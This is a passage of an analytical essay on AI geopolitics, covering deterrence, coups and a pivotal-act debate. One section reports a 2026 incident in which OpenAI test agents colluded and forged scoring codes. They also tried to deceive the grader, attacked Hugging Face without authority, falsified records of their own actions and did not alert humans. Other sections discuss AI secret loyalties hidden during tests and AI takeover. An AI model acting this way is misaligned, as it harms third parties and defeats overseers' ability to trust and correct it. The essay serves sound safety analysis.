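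Better security would not necessarily make the arrangement safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they call dangerously unstable. Hacking and sabotage let a state express alarm without starting a war. They do see an advantage in deterrence, because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does.

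Another criticism of MAIM is that it would keep the great powers in constant danger of a pre-emptive attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND newsletter, makes this objection and prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and four others, keeps the threat, and the powers deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". But superintelligence is delayed until 2040, all AI research is public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Public research would make thresholds much easier to check, but the plan would require an agreement far beyond anything governments have signed.

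Hendrycks and colleagues are persuasive about what frightened governments might do, but much less persuasive about whether the result would be stable. If takeoff lasted three years, rivals would have time to issue warnings, try mild sabotage and see how the frontrunner reacted, but if it lasted three months, they would probably have to choose between a severe attack and doing nothing.

### Embargoes, coalitions and theft

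Rivals that don't want to attack could refuse to trade, and an embargo can hurt quickly. China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals in April 2025, and by the end of May some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. But a car factory needs new magnets every day, while a data centre can keep running on the chips it has, so an embargo on chips and chipmaking machines would hardly slow a software explosion that lasted three months. An embargo would do more to slow the industrial build-up afterwards, particularly if the frontrunner needed foreign metals and machine tools for its robots.

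A military coalition would take longer to form but would not have to match the frontrunner's AI. Its members could put their nuclear forces on higher alert, share intelligence about the frontrunner's factories and promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. That promise matters because the frontrunner would find it easier to deal with its rivals one at a time. The frontrunner could try to prevent a coalition by offering some rivals a share of the benefits. A country that expected the frontrunner to win might accept, and each one that did would make the coalition less attractive to the rest.

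Theft is the response most likely to come in time, because it can begin before rivals detect the leader's advance. An intelligence service that has been inside an AI company for a year can copy a new model within days of its completion, without debating it with allies or announcing anything. It would still need chips to run the copy. Imitation can also begin early, since rivals are already developing their own AI.

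Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves a frontrunner with a dilemma. If rivals can steal its work, they keep pace and the frontrunner gains little from racing, but if they can't, they have a stronger reason to attack. Preventing theft can also make an attack easier, because strict secrecy tends to concentrate a project in a few guarded sites, which are better targets. It may also drive away researchers who don't want to live under surveillance.

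### Fear without a decisive advantage

Governments act on what they believe, so an advantage that could never have been decisive might still start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a simple model in which a country must decide whether to attack a frontrunner before the frontrunner's AI is ready. The war would do the country harm c, and losing its independence would do it a much greater harm V. If the country thinks the frontrunner will take its independence with probability q, it does better to attack when q × V is larger than c. If V is ten times c, it attacks once q rises above 10 percent, even if the true probability is zero.

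The model assumes the attack works. If it had only an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold would double to 20 percent, and a serious risk of nuclear escalation would raise it further. Even so, suspected weapons have led to war before. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because of weapons that turned out not to exist, though that was a far easier decision than attacking a nuclear power.

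Katzke and Futerman apply this logic to the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. On those assumptions, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In one war game about such a race, the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

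They see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of such a war. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case there is nobody to race against. The United States might hide its progress, which they think is very unlikely. Or its adversaries might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that nobody can spare any effort for safety.

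The argument is strong against someone who is certain of both assumptions, but most people are not. A government could think a decisive advantage is 20 percent likely, which is enough to justify a large AI programme but perhaps not enough to justify bombing a rival's.

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race: losing it, war, and losing control of the AI. Like Geist and Lohn, they worry about unfounded fears of a first strike. They also think hidden hacking could add to the danger of war, because one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems, and both could expect to win. A race would also raise the stakes over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

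Yet they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a visible intelligence explosion, and point out that Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba. Other researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

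### The racers' reply

People who favour racing answer that a country can't escape these dangers by slowing down alone. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, illustrate this argument with numbers. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with a result just as bad for the United States. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20.

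Aschenbrenner adds that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on alignment when it mattered most, and then the strength to negotiate safety rules for everyone. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence unopposed, and that Washington would want the safety rules when it got there. They also doubt that the race has begun. China shows little of the secrecy and technology control of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for survival.

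The racers are right about unilateral delay. A frontrunner with a three-month lead loses it by stopping for three months, and whoever takes the lead next may be more reckless. But in their example, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to below 10 percent would make holding back the safer choice, even if the agreement had serious gaps.

Katzke and Futerman model this as what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table mistakenly swaps the last two, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did.) Each state then does best by doing what the other does. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so a state should hold back if p is above one ninth, or about 11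 percent.

The argument depends on the payoff of 2 for winning. Katzke and Futerman put it that low because the winner might still suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who thinks victory would be safe and hugely beneficial might put it at 12. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival to hold back doesn't change that choice. The disagreement over whether cooperation is possible is therefore largely a disagreement over how good winning would be.

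Trust requires verification, but countries often refuse arms inspections because inspectors would learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is easier to inspect than most weapons, since its data centres would be huge and distinct from those that serve ordinary customers. If small projects become dangerous, inspectors will have to look at far more computers, which governments will like less.

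### How to promise restraint

A frontrunner could also try to convince others that it would never use a decisive advantage against them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might promise not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning not to threaten their survival. The United States would do this out of self-interest, since a country that others don't fear is less likely to suffer a preventive attack.

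Such a promise is hard to believe because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks painful today might mean little to a country whose AI had made it immensely rich and strong. There is also a type shift problem, because governments change, and so do people when they acquire power. A sincere promise by one president is therefore weak evidence of what the next will do.

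Spending money on a gesture won't by itself convince rivals that a frontrunner is peaceful, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount, wait for its advantage and then attack. It has even more reason to spend the money than a peaceful government, because it gains more from being left alone in the meantime. A penalty for breaking a promise not to attack works better, but in Patell and Guest's model it has to be at least as large as everything an aggressive government could gain from domination. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may no longer be able to.

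One of their more inventive ideas is to use AI chips as a hostage. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked another country, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so the United States would have to overpower both countries at the same time. But the United States would have to accept this dependence, and enough chips to constrain it would also tempt the host to seize them.

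Another approach is to build the promise into the technology. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but users regularly get around such refusals, and rivals would need proof that no other system existed in secret. A system that refused to plan an attack might still invent something that soldiers could use in one, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Weapons could also have built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself over a certain country. This requires only detecting the missile's location, which is much easier than judging who started a war, but its owner could still build others without the limit.

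Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Patell and Guest found that a 2014 bill left a gap because it covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by machines might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules of this kind could also frighten rivals instead of calming them, because a government that suddenly regulates AI-designed weapons may appear to expect to have them.

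These measures look weak if a country is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, but they look more useful if the country is unsure. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use the advantage to trample others. The combined chance is 15 percent, above the 10 percent threshold in the earlier example. If American promises lower the last figure to 30 percent, the combined chance falls to 9 percent and the attack no longer seems worthwhile. The promises also only have to hold until others have caught up or found another way to protect themselves.

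### Steps taken and proposed in 2026

RAND published several AI strategies in 2026. The broadest, Freedom of Action, calls for spending money now to keep options open. In the summary by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the reason is that nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is achievable, or whether countries can restrain themselves or suppress each other's programmes. The options for the United States include dominating AI development, developing AI jointly with China, halting development worldwide by agreement, and stopping its own frontier work while destroying foreign programmes if necessary. Some of the recommended spending would allow a faster response, because better knowledge of foreign AI systems and the computers they depend on would speed up detection, and emergency plans would speed up decisions. Clark complains that, in practice, the United States is spending everything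 on advancing AI and nothing on ways to slow or stop it.

Other RAND papers emphasise different parts of the problem. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the country harder to hurt, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues for a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough for people to learn to live with AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models how risks shared by the United States and China could lead them to cooperate. A country can prepare to withstand an attack without knowing what its rivals are doing, which is a clear advantage over sabotage and treaties.

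AI companies' staff and leaders have also asked for more time. In July more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In November Anthropic's chief executive made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei also wants outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

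A wait of 60 to 90 days would have given Anthropic roughly enough time to discover the false police tip. It would also interrupt an intelligence explosion, which depends on each model immediately starting work on the next. If a three-month takeoff involved four handovers, the waits would add eight to twelve months, enough for the rivals in the first timeline to finish responding before the superintelligence arrived.

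A single 90-day wait that applied only to American companies could use up nearly all of the 93-day lead their public models have over the best Chinese open-weight model, although their unreleased models may be further ahead. Amodei's proposal is therefore much easier to defend if China adopts something similar.

The two governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has published a threshold for dangerous research or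 a way to inspect the other's data centres.

The incident channel could be useful sooner than any treaty. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the following year. If an American AI escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing would have to judge within hours whether the break-in was an accident or the first stage of an attack. A warning from Washington would help if Washington had noticed the escape and Beijing believed the warning.

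## Does it matter who controls the machine?

If rivals can't respond in time, one party may end up with power that nobody else can resist. People who expect this usually care a great deal about which party it is. American advocates of an AI race want it to be the United States rather than China, while alignment researchers want people to stay in charge of the AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that this focus on control is a mistake. He thinks the danger lies in the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give whoever or whatever wields it.

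### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen starts from the premise that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and physicists had no way to learn only the harmless parts.

Superintelligence would speed up this kind of understanding and let people who now lack the skill use it. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific expertise. It worked on chemical and biological weapons and bought an Australian sheep station to look for uranium. Police found enough of the cult's sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

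Nielsen then asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is easy and cheap to make and use and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody knows of one yet. Candidates include a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems might not recognise them. He thinks fire shows the principle on a small scale, since one person can start a fire at no cost and do millions of dollars of damage. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it.

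The idea goes back to Bostrom, who in 2019 compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, people who keep inventing will eventually draw one, and only much stronger policing and global governance could then save them. Nielsen's version is more extreme because his black balls have to be cheap and easy to make, while Bostrom's can also be expensive, such as a weapon that gives great powers an incentive to strike first.

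Nielsen's last premise is that guardrails will fail. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic pathogens. Armed forces will want models without guardrails, and a government with different values will set different guardrails. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen points out that safety measures would have to work for every superintelligent system that anyone ever builds, which seems to require total surveillance.

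Nielsen concludes from these premises that keeping control of AI doesn't by itself make it safe. A company could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence, and others would then use the same ideas to build systems that obey someone worse. Alignment research may even add to the danger. Nielsen cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped set off the race to build superintelligence. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is useful up to a point but doesn't win medals if the swimmer trains nothing else.

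Nielsen's argument depends mostly on the premise that recipes for ruin exist, which nobody can check. He discussed it by email with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thinks such recipes are extremely unlikely to exist, and he says neither could prove the other wrong. If the acquaintance is right, controlling AI would remove much more of the danger than Nielsen thinks.

An aligned superintelligence might also foresee which inventions are too dangerous and help people avoid them. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. But his foresight didn't prevent the atomic bomb, and one laboratory's foresight helps only if the others hold back too.

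Nielsen accepts that societies usually cope with new technology by fixing problems as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. He expects this to keep working for a while, but it fails if discoveries come faster than institutions can adapt. Experts may not see such discoveries coming, as when Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the time, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

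### Many holders or one

Nielsen fears mainly that the power to destroy will spread to many people. People who worry about a decisive strategic advantage fear that one party will hold overwhelming power alone. Both could follow from the same advances in AI, but they often call for opposite remedies:

| Measure | If many could destroy the world | If one could dominate it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights of the best models | Worse | Better |
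| Put all advanced AI into one guarded project | Better | Worse |
| Use AI to watch everyone | Better | Worse |
| Stockpile vaccines and protective equipment | Better | Little effect |
| Place independent inspectors in AI companies | Some help | Better |

Surveillance shows the conflict most clearly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI able to process vast amounts of data could identify a bioterrorist or a group plotting a coup, but also every dissident in a dictatorship. Bostrom described a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers screen the recordings. Such a system might stop a lone attacker who knew how to cause mass destruction, but it would also help whoever ran it stay in power permanently.

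Open models raise the opposite problem, since they could spread power too widely. In 2023 Nielsen thought that publishing them might distribute power more fairly in the short run but would make matters worse in the long run, when people would have too much of it. By 2025 he tentatively favoured open models at the frontier, partly because outsiders can test them much more thoroughly than closed ones. He also suggested that anyone working on AI safety ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up defences and institutions elsewhere.

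A partial solution is to spread the means of protection without spreading the means of attack. Lamps that kill airborne germs, for instance, make an engineered virus less dangerous without giving anyone control over others. But they would be no use against a drone army, and nobody can stockpile protection against a weapon they haven't thought of.

The two dangers may also arrive one after the other. Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive and later ones to be cheap. If only one company could afford to train a system, and algorithms kept improving as fast as MIRI estimated, groups with a thousandth of the company's computing power could train an equivalent system about two years later. The company or its government would have those two years to decide whether to let them do so.

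### A weak thesis and a strong one

Nielsen writes that if AI confers far more destructive power than people have now, it doesn't matter whether humans control it. This could mean that a large enough lead is dangerous in anyone's hands (the weak thesis) or that it makes no difference who holds it (the strong thesis). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent under the best possible holder and 90 percent under the worst accepts the weak thesis but rejects the strong one.

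The weak thesis is hard to deny, because the power can outlast whoever first holds it. Suppose a trustworthy government has a decisive advantage, with a 1 percent chance each year that the advantage passes to someone who would abuse it. The chance of this happening at least once in fifty years is 39 percent.

The strong thesis comes close to the truth if very many parties have the power to destroy. Imagine 1,000 groups that each possess a recipe for ruin. Of these, 990 would never use it, and the other ten each have a 5 percent chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so in the first year is 40 percent. Making the 990 more virtuous would not change this, since the risk comes from the other ten, and it hardly matters whether those ten are people or machines.

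If only one party has the power, nobody else's character, good or bad, can offset that party's. The strong thesis then requires every possible holder to act in much the same way, which is much harder to believe.

### Four holders with equal capability

To test the strong thesis, suppose the same decisive advantage belonged in turn to an elected government, a dictator, a company and an AI with its own goals.

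| Holder | What checks it? | Can anyone replace it? | Does it want humans to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Courts, legislature, press, officials who can refuse orders | Voters can, if elections continue | Yes, though it owes most to its own citizens |
| Dictator | Supporters, for as long as they are necessary | A coup or revolt might, and death eventually will | Almost always, though perhaps not everyone |
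| Company | The state, its staff and its owners | Its board can dismiss the chief executive, and a state can seize it | Yes, though it has no duty to most people |
| AI with its own goals | Nothing outside it | Nobody, unless it allows this | Only if its goals happen to require it |

An elected government has the most checks on its power, but they all depend on people obeying them. A court has no army, and a president whose machines could put down any resistance would not have to accept its rulings. Habit may provide some restraint. Nielsen mentions that the United States has never had a military coup despite the astounding power of its armed forces, and suggests studying why. Another weakness of elected government is that most of humanity can't vote in the leading country's elections. Democracies have often treated foreigners much worse than their own citizens, including in colonies that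 had no say.

Dictators too depend on soldiers, police and administrators, who can desert or overthrow them. Dictators also die, which has sometimes brought rapid change. Within a few years of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors had released most of the prisoners in the Soviet labour camps. AI could remove both limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies whenever necessary. The regime could then pass on its aims unchanged.

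Even a cruel dictator, however, is a human being, usually with relatives, admirers and some wish to be remembered well. That makes extinction unlikely but not impossible, since the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo were also human and tried to bring about the apocalypse. Mass murder and centuries of oppression would also remain possible.

If a company gained such an advantage, whether by outgrowing the world economy or by inventing a weapon, its owners and staff would want to live, but it would have no constitution, no citizens and no legal duty to govern well. Internal checks can still constrain a company. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had enough power to overrule the board that supervised him, but a company that relied on AI for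 its research would no longer have to fear its staff leaving.

An AI with its own goals differs from the other three in all these respects. It doesn't age, and it can copy its goals exactly. If it had a decisive advantage, people could no longer switch it off or correct it against its will. It could harm them without hating them. Nielsen observes that colonial powers often destroyed native peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were in the way. An AI that wanted land and energy for its own purposes might do the same to all of humanity once it no longer needed people to maintain its hardware.

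The strong thesis therefore fails. Given equal capability, each of the human holders would very probably leave most people alive, while the AI might not. The difference between an elected government and a dictator is also large, although it shrinks if the government no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A person might reasonably prefer some AIs to some dictators, since an AI that cared about people and accepted correction would be a better ruler than Stalin. However, nobody yet knows how to build such an AI reliably.

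### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works with Nielsen at the Astera Institute, raised the related objection that if a singleton is coming, for better or worse, then "alignment is the goal" after all. A singleton could stop everyone else from building a less careful AI or using a recipe for ruin, so the spread of destructive power would no longer be the main problem, and the future would depend on the singleton's goals.

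Nielsen replied that he had never denied that alignment was a goal. He calls it a subsidiary goal and says companies will always spend plenty on it because it helps them sell their products, so he thinks an extra researcher would do more good elsewhere. He adds that alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely but brought it closer in time, and he admits the question is very complicated.

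Nielsen's reply doesn't address Byrnes's point about what decides the outcome, because it is about where one more person should work. Nielsen could be right that alignment already attracts enough researchers, and Byrnes would still be right that a failure of alignment would be fatal under a singleton. Nielsen also writes in his essay that other parties will build conflicting superintelligences unless one organisation rises to totalitarian dominance. That exception is the case in which somebody has a decisive advantage.

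But alignment settles less than Byrnes's remark suggests. If an AI reliably does what its operator wants and has a decisive advantage, its operator rules the world. Alignment would then ensure only that the ruler is human, and which human rules would depend on who can give the AI instructions.

### How control could narrow inside a country

A phrase such as "the United States wins" hides this last question. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take power inside a country with strong institutions.

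Seizing power has always required many people's help, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. A larger plot is also more likely to be exposed. If each member has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 90 percent with ten members and about 0.004 percent with a thousand. These figures are rough because real conspirators influence each other, but replacing a thousand people with machines would remove most of the danger of exposure.

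Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could make such a plot possible. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else, whereas human officials also feel bound by the law. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which the systems would conceal during tests and might pass on to successors they helped build. Or a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons development before anyone else had anything comparable.

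The plotters could take over an existing automated army or build a new one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one lethal, beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. The calculation uses half the drone volume that its own dimensions imply, but even at the correct volume, roughly eight billion drones would just about fill the hangar. A coup would need far fewer. Five million drones of that size, enough for every inhabitant of a large capital, would fit into three shipping containers.

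Several safeguards could restore some of the checks on power that AI removes. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might. Independent auditors could search the systems for secret loyalties. Companies and governments could give several institutions access to the best AI, so that a legislature or court would have advice as good as the president's. These measures are much easier to introduce before anyone has a decisive advantage, since afterwards its holder would have to agree to them.

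A person who carried out such a coup might not remain in charge for long. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. This would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. The same reader granted that if the AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotter, this would be evidence that alignment had worked. However, the plotter would get that evidence only after risking everything on the AI being aligned.

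### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Training AI to refuse certain orders raises the question of who decides which ones. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over this in public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the undisputed facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

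On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The company had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to give in. Otherwise Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and that afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

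Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November.

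The government's supporters have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but shouldn't supply technology that the armed forces depend on while keeping control over lawful uses of it. If a company could decide which wars its AI was used in, an unelected chief executive would hold part of the power that voters gave to the president. During the appeal hearing in May, two of the judges also worried that the model was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling it "a fundamental black box". As the government conceded in the California case, that worry applies to every such model, whoever makes it.

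Yet the "veto" was only a clause in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions, and couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying from someone else. A single company's refusal is therefore a weak check on a government, and it becomes weaker as more companies offer comparable models. The two forbidden uses matter a great deal for a coup, since someone planning one would want to watch citizens and have weapons that need no soldiers. The law offers less protection if the people in power can change it or their lawyers can reinterpret it.

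The dispute also shows that a state can now threaten, compel or exclude even one of the world's leading AI companies, so a company would be unlikely to keep a decisive advantage for itself if its government recognised the advantage in time. Courts can still restrain the state, but slowly. The first final ruling came exactly six months after the president's order. At that pace, an AI that took three months to become superintelligent would do so before a court had finally decided who was entitled to give it orders.

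### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

There is little evidence about AIs holding that kind of power, because none ever has. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found during a six-day investigation at OpenAI.

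OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board over the following days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

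Within hours, the agents had worked out how to forge the secret codes. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each code, so they tried to deceive it. One agent directed much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

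The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase soon took part. One that refused had concluded that another agent was uploading malicious data. A reader on LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also appeared, asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. But its private refusal did not stop the attack. According to the explainer *The Hugging Face Incident*, at least three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no sign that any of them tried.

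This weakens the hope that AI soldiers and officials would resist a coup, as some human ones do. If 1,200 people each had an independent 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, somebody almost certainly would. But the agents were copies of a few models, so they tended to make the same choice. If the developers had trained those models to report wrongdoing reliably, the same similarity would have led hundreds of agents to raise the alarm at once.

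The break-in also weakens the idea that an AI made of many copies would be too divided to act. The agents came from different models, had separate tasks and weren't meant to meet, yet they divided up the work and invented rules for sharing equipment. Their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict, but human conspirators have succeeded with less cooperation than this.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were seeking power over people. OpenAI was testing them on hacking, so their hacking is unsurprising, and they were far less capable than a superintelligence. The evidence also has gaps. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though the investigators report no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they mention. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of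 the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

The agents had nothing against Hugging Face. They attacked it in pursuit of a trivial goal, because it seemed to have information they could use. The same indifference makes an AI with its own goals the worst of the four holders, although here people could still end the test. The incident also counts against Nielsen's claim that the market will supply enough alignment. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent its agents from attacking another company, and it had far more money to spend on the problem than any university. Companies may supply the alignment that customers notice, such as polite answers, while neglecting how hundreds of agents behave when they think only a scoring program is checking.

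In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote out their reasoning and did little to hide it from people, focusing instead on fooling the scoring program. More capable agents might realise that people read the transcripts too.

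## Should anyone plan a pivotal act? Single acts and shared processes

Even if one laboratory built a safe and very powerful AI, a competitor might soon build an AI with goals of its own. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 and 2022 that the laboratory would have to use its AI to stop its competitors, because nothing else would stop them in time.

### The argument

Yudkowsky makes the case in *AGI Ruin* and in a long written conversation that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in September 2021. Richard Ngo, a researcher who works on AI governance, questioned him about several of the steps. Laid out as premises, the argument goes like this:

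1. If one laboratory aligns its own AI, this does not stop others from building unaligned AI that kills everyone.
2. Others will be able to build it within about three months to two years.
3. Persuasion and regulation will not stop them.
4. No AI weak enough to be harmless can stop them either.
5. Therefore the first careful builder must use a powerful AI to end the danger.

Yudkowsky has asked readers of the conversation not to present any single point as his main one, because he tends to dwell on whatever the other person doubts. The conclusion needs all four premises, and people have disputed each of them.

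### Would others follow within two years?

The first premise is the least disputed. Andrew Critch, who opposes planning for pivotal acts, accepts it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. One of his readers did not, and suggested that the leading project could make humanity harder to hurt by using its AI to supply vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach agreements. The reader later conceded that a project that spends time on safety may fall behind those that don't, and would then be unable to protect anyone.

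Yudkowsky's estimate of three months to two years assumed a good case, in which only a very few parties had AGI and all were willing to hold back. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to destroy the world. If the biggest companies agreed to hold back, that would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models, at the short end of his range.

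Ngo objected that a pessimist in the 1930s could have made the same argument about nuclear weapons, predicting that anyone would be able to build one in the back yard thirty years after the first bomb. In a second conversation, published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had turned out surprisingly well. But Yudkowsky thought they had been easier to control than AI would be, because not every country can mine uranium and enriching it took advanced centrifuges. He also argued that bombs don't make money, whereas an AI produces more wealth as it gets more powerful, up to some unmarked point at which it destroys everything.

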